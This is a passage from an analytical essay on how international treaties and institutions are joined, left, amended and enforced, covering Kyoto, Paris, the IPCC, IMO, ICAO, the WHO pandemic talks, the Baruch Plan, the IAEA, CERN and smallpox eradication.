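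The Kyoto Protocol could take effect only after 55 countries had ratified it, including industrial countries responsible for 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States accounted for about 36 per cent and Russia for about 17, so after the United States refused to ratify, the protocol could not take effect without Russia. Russia ratified in late 2004, after the European Union had agreed to back its bid to join the World Trade Organization (WTO). A high minimum protects early joiners, but it also lets a big country that holds out demand concessions.

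The Kyoto Protocol did not restrict trade with non-members. A member that missed its emissions target would have the shortfall plus 30 per cent deducted from its allowance for the next period, but it could avoid this by refusing a target for that period or by leaving. Canada had promised to cut its emissions to 6 per cent below their 1990 level, but they were about 17 per cent above it. In December 2011 its government gave notice that it would withdraw, and environment minister Peter Kent said that staying in would mean spending C$14 billion on credits from other countries. Canada left a year later without a fine or trade penalty. Japan and Russia stayed in but declined new targets.

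Economists disagree over whether the Kyoto Protocol cut emissions. Comparing countries with targets to countries without them is unreliable, since governments that ratify may be greener to begin with. In *Kyoto and the carbon footprint of nations*, Aichele and Felbermayr (2012) therefore used membership of the International Criminal Court to predict which countries would ratify, reasoning that it reflects a willingness to join treaties and does not directly affect emissions. They found that a Kyoto target cut a country's domestic emissions by about 7 per cent. Its carbon footprint, which includes the emissions from making its imports, did not change, because the share of imported emissions rose.

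Almer and Winkler (2017), in *Analyzing the effectiveness of international environmental policies*, compared each major emitter with a weighted mix of countries without targets whose emissions had tracked its own before Kyoto. After ratification, the emitters' emissions were hardly lower than those of the comparison mixes. Maamoun (2019), in *The Kyoto protocol*, applied a related method to the whole group and found emissions about 7 per cent below what they would have been without the treaty. An effect of that size is easy to miss country by country, particularly with the 2008 recession in the middle of the period, so the results may conflict less than they seem to. Even the favourable estimate is small, and Aichele and Felbermayr's finding on imports suggests that some of the reduction came from emissions moving abroad.

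### Paris

The Paris Agreement of 2015 replaced negotiated targets with ones that each government sets for itself. Governments must submit a new target every five years and report on their progress. They are legally required to have a target but not to meet it, and the committee that reviews compliance cannot punish anyone. The agreement needed 55 parties with 55 per cent of world emissions to enter into force. It reached that minimum in less than a year, and nearly every state joined.

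Political scientists use "depth" to mean how far a treaty's requirements go beyond what its members would have done anyway. Paris negotiators accepted very little depth in return for much wider membership than Kyoto's emission limits ever had. They also wanted to avoid a US Senate vote, because a treaty with binding cuts would have needed the support of 67 senators. Presidents Obama and Biden joined Paris without a new vote by relying on the 1992 UN climate convention, which the Senate had ratified unanimously, as Associated Press' *Experts say Trump pullout from UN climate fighting will hurt world* (2026) explains.

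Global emissions have kept rising under the Paris Agreement, but projections of future warming have fallen. In its 2025 report, UNEP projected about 2.8 °C of warming this century under existing policies, compared with 3 to 3.5 °C when governments adopted the agreement. Cheap solar panels and batteries would have produced some of that improvement even without the agreement. In October 2026, UNEP concluded that the American exit threatens to raise warming considerably, according to ANP's *VN-rapport* (2026).

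The yearly meetings are not going well either. Libnanews' *COP31* reports that the thirty-first, in Antalya, ended on 22 November 2026 without agreement on either of the two political texts the Turkish presidency had proposed. Governments did adopt a timetable for discussing finance until 2028 and chose UNEP to host a technology centre. In Common Dreams' *'COP32 Must Not Repeat This Betrayal,' Campaigners Say After Failed Climate Summit*, Ani Dasgupta of the World Resources Institute, a research group, blamed political leaders, not the Paris Agreement. That may be fair, but an agreement that depends on what leaders volunteer has no other way to secure action when they volunteer little.

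### Climate clubs and the European carbon charge

To discourage free riding, Nordhaus proposes a climate club that applies the Montreal Protocol's use of trade restrictions to carbon. Members agree on a minimum domestic price for carbon dioxide and charge a small, uniform percentage tariff on all imports from non-members. In his model of 15 regions, treaties without penalties achieved only minimal cuts, while small tariffs produced a large, stable club that made deep cuts. He chose a uniform tariff because a charge on the carbon in each product would affect too few goods to persuade governments to join.

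The model does not include a trade war, but real outsiders would probably retaliate. Flat tariffs of this kind would also break current WTO rules. A tariff that brings countries in at a modest carbon price is too small at a high one, because membership then costs more.

The European Union's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism tests part of the idea. Since 1 January 2026 importers of steel, aluminium, cement, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity have owed a charge on the emissions from producing them, at the EU's carbon price, less any carbon price already paid abroad. The mechanism has no members and no penalty for staying out, and it doesn't cover most trade. The deduction still gives foreign governments a reason to price carbon themselves, because they then keep revenue that would otherwise go to Europe. Turkey has legislated for a carbon market, India is building one, and China extended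 its own to steel, cement and aluminium in 2025. All three also had domestic reasons, so the charge was only part of the reason they acted. Russia has challenged the mechanism at the WTO.

### The American exits of 2025 and 2026

Donald Trump began pulling the United States out of international bodies on the day he returned to office in January 2025. A year later he signed an order, *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (Federal Register, 2026). It lists 66 bodies to leave, 31 of them in the UN system. They include the climate convention, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN Population Fund and the International Cotton Advisory Committee. Some, such as the UN's economic department, have no member states, and for these the order means ending participation or funding as far as the law permits.

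| Body or treaty | Notice or announcement | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Paris Agreement | January 2025 | Out since 27 January 2026 |
| World Health Organization (WHO) | January 2025 | Washington says it left on 22 January 2026; WHO's members have not accepted this |
| UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency | July 2025 | Leaves at the end of December 2026 |
| UN climate convention | February 2026 | Leaves on 27 February 2027 |
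| GRECO, a European anti-corruption group | September 2026 | Notice given |

The two climate dates come from the UN's official notices, both headed *United States of America*, one from 2025 and one from 2026. Each quotes an exit clause that lets a party leave by letter, at one year's notice, once three years have passed since it joined. Coming back can be as simple. The United States first left Paris in November 2020 and was in again three months later. The convention may be harder to re-enter, because lawyers disagree over whether a future president would need two-thirds of the Senate again, as Sengupta explains in *What is the UNFCCC and why is the US pulling out?*

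Formal limits on leaving have done little to keep the United States in the WHO. The WHO's constitution has no withdrawal clause, but the United States reserved a right to leave when it joined in 1948, on condition that it gave a year's notice and paid what it owed. It still owes about $280 million for 2024–25, according to Health Policy Watch's *World Health Assembly to Suspend USA's Voting Rights, Retains Iran's* (2026). The *Fact Sheet* from the US health department (HHS) nevertheless treats the withdrawal as legally complete. In May 2026 a committee of member states agreed to suspend the American vote from May 2027 if the bill is still unpaid. That penalty means little to a government that has already recalled its staff.

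Argentina also gave notice, though it had not reserved the right to withdraw. The Assembly took note and decided that no further action was desirable for now. Seven Soviet-bloc states had tried to leave in 1949 and 1950. The lack of a withdrawal clause in WHO's constitution did not keep states in, but it made returning easy. WHO listed the seven as inactive, and when they came back a few years later they paid a fraction of their arrears and did not have to join again.

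The institutions have borne most of the cost of these exits. WHO cut its planned base budget by 21 per cent, to $4.2 billion, and laid off nearly a quarter of its staff. The climate convention's office normally gets about a fifth of its core budget from the United States, and in 2025 Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor of New York, covered the gap.

The Montreal Protocol is not among the 66. If the United States left it, Article 4 would require the other parties to stop trading the controlled chemicals with American companies, unless the United States kept meeting the limits. But Article 4 may not be why the protocol stayed off the list, because American refrigerant makers had lobbied for its Kigali Amendment, which the Senate approved by 69 votes to 27 in 2022. Still, the list omits most bodies that deal with trade or safety, including the International Civil Aviation Organization and the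 International Atomic Energy Agency.

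## How institutions settle the facts and write the rules

After joining a treaty, governments still have to agree on what is happening, and then on what each must do about it. A government that dislikes a rule may find it easier to dispute the evidence than to refuse the rule openly. Climate negotiators therefore take their evidence from a separate body, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC).

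### How the IPCC agrees on the science

Two UN agencies founded the IPCC in 1988, and 195 states belong to it. Volunteer scientists review published studies for it, and it does no research of its own. Every five to seven years the scientists produce a set of reports on the physical climate, the effects of warming and ways to cut emissions. Governments elect the bureau, the scientists who manage the work, and they agree on an outline for each report before writing begins. For the reports now under way, governments and observer organisations nominated 3,771 people, and the IPCC chose 664 of them, from 111 countries.

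The authors send drafts to outside experts and governments for comment. Each full report runs to more than 1,000 pages, and a smaller team condenses it into a summary for policymakers of about 30 pages. Few people read more than the summary, which governments approve line by line.

*The Politics of Approval* describes these sessions, drawing on interviews with participants. The authors responsible for a passage sit on the podium and explain the science behind it. A delegate who wants different wording has to argue from the full report or from the IPCC's procedures, and the authors judge whether the new wording still fits the evidence. Governments can make a sentence vaguer or have it deleted, but they can't easily insert a finding that the chapters don't support. Once they approve the summary, they accept the full report without going through it line by line. After that, authors may change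 the report only to correct small errors or to match the summary, according to an IPCC fact sheet (2024).

The work is slow. *Controversy over "losses and damages" and solar radiation modification* (Bomzan, 2022) reports that in February 2022 delegates needed two weeks for a 35-page summary. Some findings are dropped in the process. In 2023 Finland wanted a summary to name fossil fuels as the root cause of climate change, but the line was left out after Saudi Arabia objected, according to EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text*.

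Governments also don't arrive equally prepared. The United States, Germany and Britain supplied 34 per cent of the authors who drafted the summaries in the last two rounds. In an IPCC survey of its members, six of the 19 developing and ex-communist countries that replied had done no national review of the earlier reports. *The Politics of Approval* notes that a delegation without such a review can make only general comments.

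Approving IPCC reports is laborious, but governments then find them hard to dispute, since each had the chance to object. When the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, gave its opinion on climate change in July 2025, it treated the IPCC's reports as the best available science. The judges had met IPCC scientists beforehand, according to DLA Piper (2025), and the opinion was unanimous. Governments can still resist findings they have approved. The United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait all took part in approving the 2018 report on 1.5 °C of warming, then stopped that year's climate conference from formally recognising it, according to The Conversation's *Inside the political struggle at the IPCC*.

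Governments now have to agree on the schedule for the IPCC's reports as well as the wording. The last round of reports ran from October 2015 to July 2023. For the current round, the IPCC's managers proposed approving the three main reports between May and July 2028, in time for that November's review of progress under the Paris Agreement. Small island states, the poorest countries and many rich ones agreed. Saudi Arabia, India, Russia and several others wanted two of the three reports in 2029, according to Asianet Newsable's *Deadlock Over Climate Science Schedule Raises Fresh Questions* (2026). Governments failed to settle the dates at six meetings in a row.

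Those asking for more time have a serious reason, though some also have an interest in selling oil. Joyce Kimutai, a climate scientist who represents Kenya, says in *Inside the deadlock at the world's top climate science body* (2026) that a very quick process "wouldn't be inclusive", because scientists from poorer countries struggle to publish in time and to take leave for unpaid work. Zambia faces the same difficulty but thought 2028 was possible if reviews did not overlap and poorer countries got more help. Down To Earth's *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* (2026) reports that on 4 December 2026 the members agreed on a budget for 2027 and put off deciding the dates until a meeting in Singapore in March. The UN's new scientific panel on AI is meant to report every year, which would leave no time for a procedure like this one.

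### Consensus and voting

Most treaty talks work by consensus, which means that a text passes if no delegate formally objects, even if some do not support it. Any delegate can therefore block a text.

The talks on plastic pollution show how a need for consensus can block a treaty. In March 2022 governments agreed to write a binding treaty by the end of 2024. The draft rules of procedure let them vote by two-thirds if every attempt at consensus failed. Saudi Arabia, Russia, India and others opposed that provision, and in Paris in 2023 delegates spent about two days of a five-day session arguing over it without settling it, so in practice they needed consensus on everything. By the end of 2024 around a hundred countries wanted the treaty to limit how much plastic the world makes, while oil and petrochemical producers wanted it to deal only with waste. The producers could block the limits simply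 by continuing to object, and both the session in Busan that year and another in Geneva in August 2025 ended without a treaty.

If a vote is possible, a delegation that expects to lose has a reason to compromise first. A vote also lets the majority go ahead if compromise fails. In March 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates sales of conventional weapons. Its supporters took the same text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it within a week by 154 votes to three. The vote settled only the wording, and each state could still decline to join. Russia and the United States, two of the largest arms exporters, are not parties. A majority can produce a treaty sooner, but often without some of the states that matter most.

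Under an existing treaty such as the Montreal Protocol, a vote can bind even the governments that lose it. Shipping and aviation use a milder rule that treats a government as consenting unless it objects.

### Ships: silence as consent

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), a UN agency, administers more than 50 agreements on safety at sea, pollution and liability. Its early treaties could be amended only if a share of the parties, usually two-thirds, formally accepted the change, and many governments never got round to it. Between 1966 and 1973 governments adopted six sets of amendments to the 1960 convention on safety at sea, but none received enough acceptances to take effect, according to IMO's *Conventions*. i-law's *1971 (Tanks) Amendments to the International Convention for the Prevention of Pollution* still lists an October 1971 amendment on the tanks of oil tankers as "not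 yet in force".

In the 1970s IMO's members adopted tacit acceptance, which counts silence as consent. Under the 1974 safety convention, most technical amendments count as accepted after two years, or as little as one if the committee chooses, unless objections come from more than a third of the parties or from parties that own at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. If a treaty has 150 parties, of which 60 accept an amendment, ten object and 80 never reply, the amendment fails under the old rule because it needs 100 acceptances. Under tacit acceptance it passes, since there are fewer than 51 objections, unless the ten objectors own at least half of the tonnage.

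The ten governments that objected are not bound, so the procedure formally respects sovereignty. It works by binding the 80 that stayed silent, which most likely don't oppose the rule and just haven't done the paperwork. Amendments now generally take effect within 18 to 24 months. IMO kept the old method for its own constitution, and a 1993 amendment to enlarge its governing council took effect only in November 2002, according to the United Nations Treaty Collection.

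IMO has no power to enforce any of this. The state whose flag a ship flies must inspect it, certify it and punish its owner for violations. This arrangement is weak because owners can choose a flag, and some registries compete for their business. The safety convention therefore also lets the country where a ship docks check it. An inspector with clear grounds to think the ship doesn't match its certificate can keep it in port until it is safe to sail.

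### Aircraft: standards and audits

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) manages more than 12,000 standards and recommended practices on subjects from pilot licences to runway markings. These are in 19 annexes to its founding treaty, the Chicago Convention of 1944, so governments can change them without amending the treaty itself.

Panels of specialists draft a change to an ICAO standard, and a technical commission reviews it and sends it to governments and industry for comment. The council adopts it if two-thirds of its members agree. According to ICAO, a proposal typically takes about two years to reach adoption. Governments then have three months to register disapproval, though a majority has never done so, according to *ICAO Amendment Process*. Unless a majority disapproves, the standard becomes effective about four months after adoption, and governments must apply it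 about four months after that. The whole process takes a little under three years.

A government that can't or won't comply with an ICAO standard may notify the agency of a "difference", ideally at least a month before the standard applies. Aviation law is therefore less binding than its reputation suggests, and states obey it mostly because of how other states can respond. Under the Chicago Convention, a country must recognise another's aircraft and pilot certificates if they meet the minimum standards, but may refuse them otherwise. An airline whose home regulator falls short therefore risks losing its foreign routes.

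ICAO's audits show where countries fall short of its standards. Since 1999 it has examined national regulators, not airlines, to check whether each country has the laws, inspectors and licensing procedures that the standards require. In 2015 it published a serious safety concern about how Thailand certified its airlines. ICAO had no power to ground aircraft, but Japan and South Korea stopped Thai carriers from adding flights, and Thailand reorganised its regulator and certified the airlines again. ICAO withdrew the warning in October 2017. IMO made similar audits of its members compulsory in 2016, and the Financial Action Task Force reviews how countries apply its rules on money laundering.

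Listing poor performers works so well in aviation partly because flying is close to a coordination game, in which countries benefit from following the same rules. A list would do less where countries gain from breaking the rule and others have no sanction comparable to closing their airports.

### The Pandemic Agreement

In December 2021, during covid-19, WHO's members agreed to negotiate a treaty on pandemics. They missed their first deadline, in May 2024, and adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. It is not yet in force, because they cannot sign it until they finish an annex on the hardest subject.

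Under the annex, countries where a dangerous pathogen appears would quickly share samples and its genetic sequence with the world's laboratories. In return, manufacturers that take part would make a fifth of their pandemic vaccines, drugs and tests available to WHO as they produce them, donating at least half of that share. Poorer countries remember what happened in 2007, when Indonesia stopped sending WHO samples of bird flu after learning that an Australian company had developed a vaccine from an Indonesian strain. WHO's members responded in 2011 with a framework for influenza, under which companies that receive samples sign contracts promising something in return.

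A laboratory that wants a pathogen sample has to ask for it, so the supplier can easily require a contract. A genetic sequence is harder to control because it is a file that anyone can copy. Developing countries want users to identify themselves and accept enforceable terms, whereas richer countries want anonymous access, according to Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit*. The argument for open access is speed. In January 2020 Moderna designed its covid-19 vaccine within days of Chinese scientists putting the sequence online, and having to sign terms first might have delayed it. But if nobody knows who used a sequence, nobody can ask the user for vaccines, and poorer countries would be giving up the one thing they have to bargain with. A registration step that took minutes might satisfy both concerns, but it would still be unclear who would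 sue a company that broke its promise.

Negotiators are also still divided over definitions. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, reports that in September they were still discussing what counts as a pathogen with pandemic potential, and whether to leave out influenza, which the 2011 framework covers. They had meant to finish the annex for the World Health Assembly of May 2026, which instead gave them another year. After a two-week round in November, members again promised a text for May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). States can sign only after the Assembly adopts the annex, and then 60 of them must ratify. If everything goes to plan, governments will have taken about five and a half years to reach the point where they can sign.

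### What a faster rule costs

Over much the same period, the same governments changed other pandemic rules much more quickly. In June 2024 they amended the International Health Regulations, which cover matters such as reporting outbreaks. WHO's constitution makes such regulations binding on every member that doesn't reject them in time. The amendments took effect in September 2025, but not for the United States, which had rejected them. But the constitution allows this method only for a short list of subjects, such as quarantine and diagnostic standards, and a duty to share vaccines isn't among them.

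| Rule | What brings it into force | Time from adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation standard | No majority of states disapproves | About 4 months, applied after 8 |
| Health Regulations, 2024 amendments | Binds each state that doesn't reject it | 15 months |
| Ship safety amendment | Too few parties object | 18 to 24 months |
| IMO constitution, 1993 amendment | Two-thirds of members accept | 9 years |
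| Pandemic Agreement | Annex, then 60 ratifications | Not in force after 18 months |

Governments can go faster still when they hand the details to a technical committee. ICAO's rules on dangerous cargo are in a manual that its council can revise without the usual round of disapprovals. In February 2016, after tests showed that burning lithium-ion batteries could overwhelm an aircraft's fire protection, the council banned them as cargo on passenger flights from 1 April, less than six weeks later. But change can be slow even when the procedure is quick. After a Malaysian airliner vanished in March 2014, ICAO adopted a standard in November 2015 that airlines should track their aircraft every 15 minutes over oceans, but gave them until November 2018 to comply.

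All these shortcuts take away some of a country's consent to the rules that bind it. When a parliament ratifies a treaty with technical annexes, it approves in advance changes that it will probably never debate. Under tacit acceptance, an amendment binds a country whose small ministry hasn't read it as firmly as one that helped to draft it. Technical committees favour countries and companies that can afford to send specialists. Few governments mind when the subject is lifeboats, since most of them want the same thing and a poor rule does limited harm.

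Governments mind much more when a rule redistributes money. In October 2025 IMO members met to adopt a charge on greenhouse gas emissions from ships. The charge was an amendment to an annex, so tacit acceptance could have brought it into force in 2027. Opposing governments knew that objecting afterwards would probably fail, so they tried to block its adoption. The United States threatened supporters with tariffs, visa restrictions and port fees, and Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn. The members voted by 57 to 49 to postpone the decision for a year.

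## Owning and sharing technology together: the Baruch Plan, the atomic agency, CERN and smallpox

In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would own the world's uranium mines and run its most dangerous nuclear plants, and the Americans would eventually give up their bombs. No such authority exists. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which governments created in 1957, inspects nuclear sites and helps countries use nuclear technology, but governments and companies own the sites.

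### Why inspection alone looked hopeless

Scientists were calling for international control before anyone had used the bomb. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr raised it with Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt in 1944 and warned Roosevelt of an arms race. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) traces the later American plans. In November 1945 Vannevar Bush, who had run the government's wartime research, suggested three stages. Countries would exchange basic science, then accept UN inspections, and finally the United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses. A month later Stalin agreed to a United Nations commission on atomic energy, which the General Assembly set up in January 1946.

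The US government now needed a proposal to make there. Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, chaired a committee that gave the work to five consultants. David Lilienthal, who ran a public power agency, led the group, which also included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer and three company executives. They visited the bomb plants, worked almost exclusively on the proposal for more than seven weeks, and in March 1946 finished what became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

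In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) concluded unanimously that outlawing the bomb and sending inspectors to check offered "no prospect of security", although it was the obvious idea and the one they had started with. Civilian and military work use the same materials and plants for much of the way, so a government that runs them for electricity needs only to decide to switch to weapons. The consultants cited an estimate that guarding a single uranium-separation plant would take 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as meters and keep track of where scientists worked. They doubted that capable people would want such a dreary job. Inspectors also can't look for a factory whose design they have never heard of. And governments that suspected each other of cheating would have a reason to start cheating themselves.

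They proposed instead that an Atomic Development Authority should own the dangerous activities outright. It would control all useful deposits of uranium and thorium, do the mining and refining, and run the reactors and separation plants that could make bomb material. Inspectors policing a ban would have to work out what a separation plant was for when they found one, but under the Authority any plant it didn't run would be illegal, whatever the owner's motive. Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* argues that a forbidden operation is far easier to spot than a lawful one put to unlawful use.

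The scheme relied on uranium being the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction. The consultants admitted that their problem would have been vastly harder if clay or iron could do the same. They also meant to leave as much as possible in national hands. Universities and companies could run small research reactors and make medical isotopes, and later build power stations, with fuel leased from the Authority. The Authority would "denature" this fuel to make it unusable in bombs, but Zaidi and Dafoe point out that this is not technically possible.

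The consultants also planned for failure. The Authority would spread its plants among countries, so that if the arrangement collapsed and governments seized what was on their soil, none would have a great advantage. The United States would keep making bombs until a later stage, whose date the report left open.

### What Baruch added

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a Wall Street financier, to present the American plan. Baruch's speech of 14 June 1946, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), kept the Authority but put more weight on punishment. The earlier report, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory, had relied more on openness and cooperation. Baruch wanted "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for five offences, including having a bomb or bomb material illegally, seizing one of the Authority's plants, and obstructing its work. No permanent member of the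 Security Council could veto the penalty. He argued that there would be little time to respond, because a country that might need several years to build a bomb from scratch might do it within twelve months if it seized an Authority plant. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once the controls and penalties were working.

Baruch also gave private industry a larger part in mining and refining, and he wanted a survey of Soviet uranium as a first step. Zaidi and Dafoe call the survey a hidden American veto, because the United States could look at the results and then walk away having given up little. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, made the same complaint at the time. He argued that the Soviet Union had two bargaining advantages, American ignorance of its uranium and of its scientific progress, and would have to give up both before the United States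 decided whether to continue.

The veto clause drew most of the criticism. Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported warm applause for the speech, followed by private talk among delegates that the clause was "unrealistic". Zaidi and Dafoe think the clause was probably worthless strategically, because if inspectors caught a great power building bombs, only the threat of war would be likely to stop it, and other countries could make that threat without a vote.

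### The Soviet answer

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later with a draft treaty that reversed the order of Baruch's plan. Governments would outlaw atomic weapons at once, destroy existing stocks within three months and pass laws to punish violators within six, according to N.Z. Press Association's *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*. One committee would organise the exchange of scientific information and another would study how to prevent misuse. The veto would stay "in any circumstances". In July Gromyko said that the Security Council could punish violators, but that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection, according to N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*. Under the Soviet plan, the United States, the only country with bombs, would have destroyed them before anyone could check what other countries were building.

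Soviet diplomats shifted their position a little that autumn. Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a scientist advising the delegation, warned Moscow that the Soviet Union appeared to oppose verification altogether. In November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Cables from Stalin's archive, which the historian David Holloway discusses in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, show how closely he followed the talks.

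On 30 December the UN commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss, 1946, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*). The report went to the Security Council, which sent it back. The commission issued two more reports and admitted stalemate in May 1948 (Wu, 1972, *The Baruch Plan*). Governments suspended the talks in November 1949, three months after the first Soviet atomic test.

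### Why the plan failed

Historians disagree about who was responsible for the plan's failure and whether it would have failed anyway. Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko emphasise a spy scandal. In early 1946 the press revealed that a Soviet ring in Canada had penetrated the American bomb project. After that, trusting Moscow with atomic secrets would have been "political suicide" for Truman, a phrase quoted in *The Atomic Bomb and the Origins of the Cold War* (2009), a Times Higher Education review of their book. They argue that Truman appointed Baruch to kill the Acheson-Lilienthal proposals. Another review, Carew's *The Atomic Bomb and the Origins of the Cold War* (2009), objects that the book fills gaps in the record with speculation. It mentions a simpler explanation from a Truman biography, that Baruch could win over the public and senior Republican senators. Truman would have appointed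 Baruch for either reason, so the appointment is weak evidence that he wanted to kill the proposals.

Wu faults American diplomacy for relying too much on a technical scheme and paying too little attention to what the Soviet Union required. Holloway's account gives less reason to think better diplomacy would have worked. Stalin had started a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his. The crash programme is firmer evidence than Gromyko's recollection.

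Zaidi and Dafoe think the Baruch Plan failed for more reasons than were needed to explain its failure. Many American officials expected their monopoly to last for years, and with the army going home they wanted the bomb to deter a Soviet invasion of western Europe. Stalin was set against foreign inspectors on Soviet soil. Even under other leaders, inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would have exposed secrets that Moscow thought its safety depended on, and any plan carried out in stages would have required one side to give something up first. Stalin's opposition is probably the best single explanation, though the United States never tested it by offering to go first.

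### Atoms for Peace

By 1953 the United States and the Soviet Union had both tested thermonuclear weapons, and nobody expected either to hand them over. In December President Eisenhower proposed a more limited plan to the UN General Assembly, in a speech known as Atoms for Peace. Governments with nuclear material would contribute part of it to an international agency, which would store it and distribute it for medicine, farming and electricity. The plan required no inspections inside the Soviet Union. Eisenhower noted in his diary that the United States could contribute two or three times as much as the Russians and still improve its relative position.

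The Soviet Union was sceptical but joined the negotiations because it saw a chance for scientific contacts and political influence, and it didn't want the Americans to dominate civilian nuclear power. It also backed India and other developing countries when they resisted inspection. Governments approved the Statute of the IAEA in October 1956, and it came into force in July 1957.

The Statute gives the agency two tasks: to spread the peaceful use of atomic energy and to ensure, so far as it can, that help given through it serves no military purpose. The store of uranium that Eisenhower proposed was written into the Statute but never became a reality. The United States offered 5,000 kilograms of fissile uranium, the Soviet Union 50 and Britain 20, but hardly anyone asked for it. Suppliers preferred to deal with customers directly because that brought them business and influence. The United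 States was signing such agreements with dozens of countries while the agency was still being negotiated.

Direct supply had fewer safeguards. Canada gave India a research reactor in the 1950s after India promised to use it peacefully, and the United States supplied heavy water for it. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in that reactor and called the test a peaceful explosion. The 1946 consultants had expected this kind of argument under a system that depended on judging motives.

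The agency's governing bodies are ordinary by UN standards. All of its roughly 180 members meet once a year in the General Conference, but a 35-seat Board of Governors makes most of the decisions. About a dozen seats are reserved for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology, so in practice the big nuclear states always have one. The Board settles most questions by simple majority, and no governor has a veto. If the Board finds that a country has broken its inspection agreement, it reports the case to the Security Council, where the veto Baruch objected to still applies.

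### The exchange in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The agency at first inspected only the plants and materials that a supplier or owner had placed under its oversight. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, gave it a much larger job. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes the treaty as setting the political and legal commitments and the agency as checking that states keep them.

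Under the NPT, the five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) may keep their nuclear weapons but must not pass them on. All other members promise never to acquire any and accept agency inspection of all their nuclear material. In return, Article IV recognises their right to civilian nuclear technology and commits members to the fullest possible exchange of it. Article VI requires every member, including the five, to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament.

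The bargain is lopsided because the countries without weapons made a precise promise that inspectors can check, while the five nuclear powers promised to negotiate, with no deadline or inspections. The world's stock of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000, but most of the cuts came from agreements between Washington and Moscow at the end of the Cold War. The last treaty limiting their long-range arsenals expired in February 2026. India refused to join the NPT, calling it discriminatory, and Pakistan and Israel also stayed out. More than 90 countries have signed a separate treaty, adopted in 2017, that bans nuclear weapons altogether, but none of the signatories has any.

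Still, about 190 states joined the NPT, probably not mainly for access to reactors, since most have never built one. A government that gives up the bomb mostly does so in return for its neighbours' promise to do the same, which inspectors check. Some also had an ally's nuclear protection. In terms of the treaty game with 20 countries, members get something outsiders don't.

### CERN

Governments jointly own CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Twelve European states signed its convention in 1953, and CERN was established the following year. None of them alone could afford an accelerator to match the American machines, and their best young physicists were leaving. Members pay in proportion to national income, and each has one vote in the governing council.

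CERN's machines have little military use. Its convention bars work for military requirements and requires the laboratory to publish its results. Publication removes most of the reason to fear that a partner will leave with the findings, since anyone can read them. West Germany was a founding member eight years after the war. Soviet physicists worked with the laboratory through much of the Cold War, but CERN ended its cooperation agreement with Russia in November 2024 over the invasion of Ukraine. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) notes that CERN is regularly proposed as a model for AI.

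### Smallpox

In 1958 a Soviet deputy health minister, Viktor Zhdanov, proposed at the World Health Assembly that the world eradicate smallpox. The Assembly agreed the next year but provided little money. In 1966 it approved, by a margin of two votes, an intensified programme with a first-year budget of $2.4 million. An American, Donald Henderson, ran the programme from Geneva.

| | |
|---|---|
| Cases in 1967 | 10 to 15 million, in more than 40 countries |
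| Deaths in 1967 | About 2 million |
| Cost, 1967–79 | About $300 million, of which about $100 million came from abroad |
| Last natural case | Somalia, October 1977 |
| WHO declares eradication | May 1980 |

The smallpox virus was an unusually good target for eradication. It infected only humans, so animals could not reintroduce it, and nearly everyone who caught it had a visible rash. The vaccine was cheap, one dose protected for years, and the freeze-dried version survived tropical heat. A new forked needle used only a quarter of the usual amount of vaccine. Health workers also found that, instead of vaccinating everyone, they could look for each outbreak and vaccinate the people around it.

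Rich countries had a selfish reason to pay for eradicating smallpox. The United States was free of the disease by 1949 but still spent about $150 million in 1968 alone on vaccination and precautions against its return. Foreign aid for the whole eradication campaign averaged under $8 million a year. The Soviet Union, which had also eliminated smallpox but then had an imported outbreak in Moscow, gave more than a billion doses of vaccine. Eradication could benefit one superpower without harming the other.

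While Soviet factories were supplying vaccine for the eradication campaign, Soviet military laboratories were secretly developing smallpox as a weapon. The last known stocks of the virus are in two laboratories, in Atlanta and Siberia, and governments have been putting off destroying the stocks since the 1990s.

### The fuel bank

The agency got a store of uranium in 2019, more than sixty years after Eisenhower's speech. Enriching uranium for reactors takes the same equipment as enriching it for bombs, so it is better if fewer countries do it. But a country that relies on foreign fuel may worry that suppliers will cut it off in a political quarrel, and the store is meant to remove that worry.

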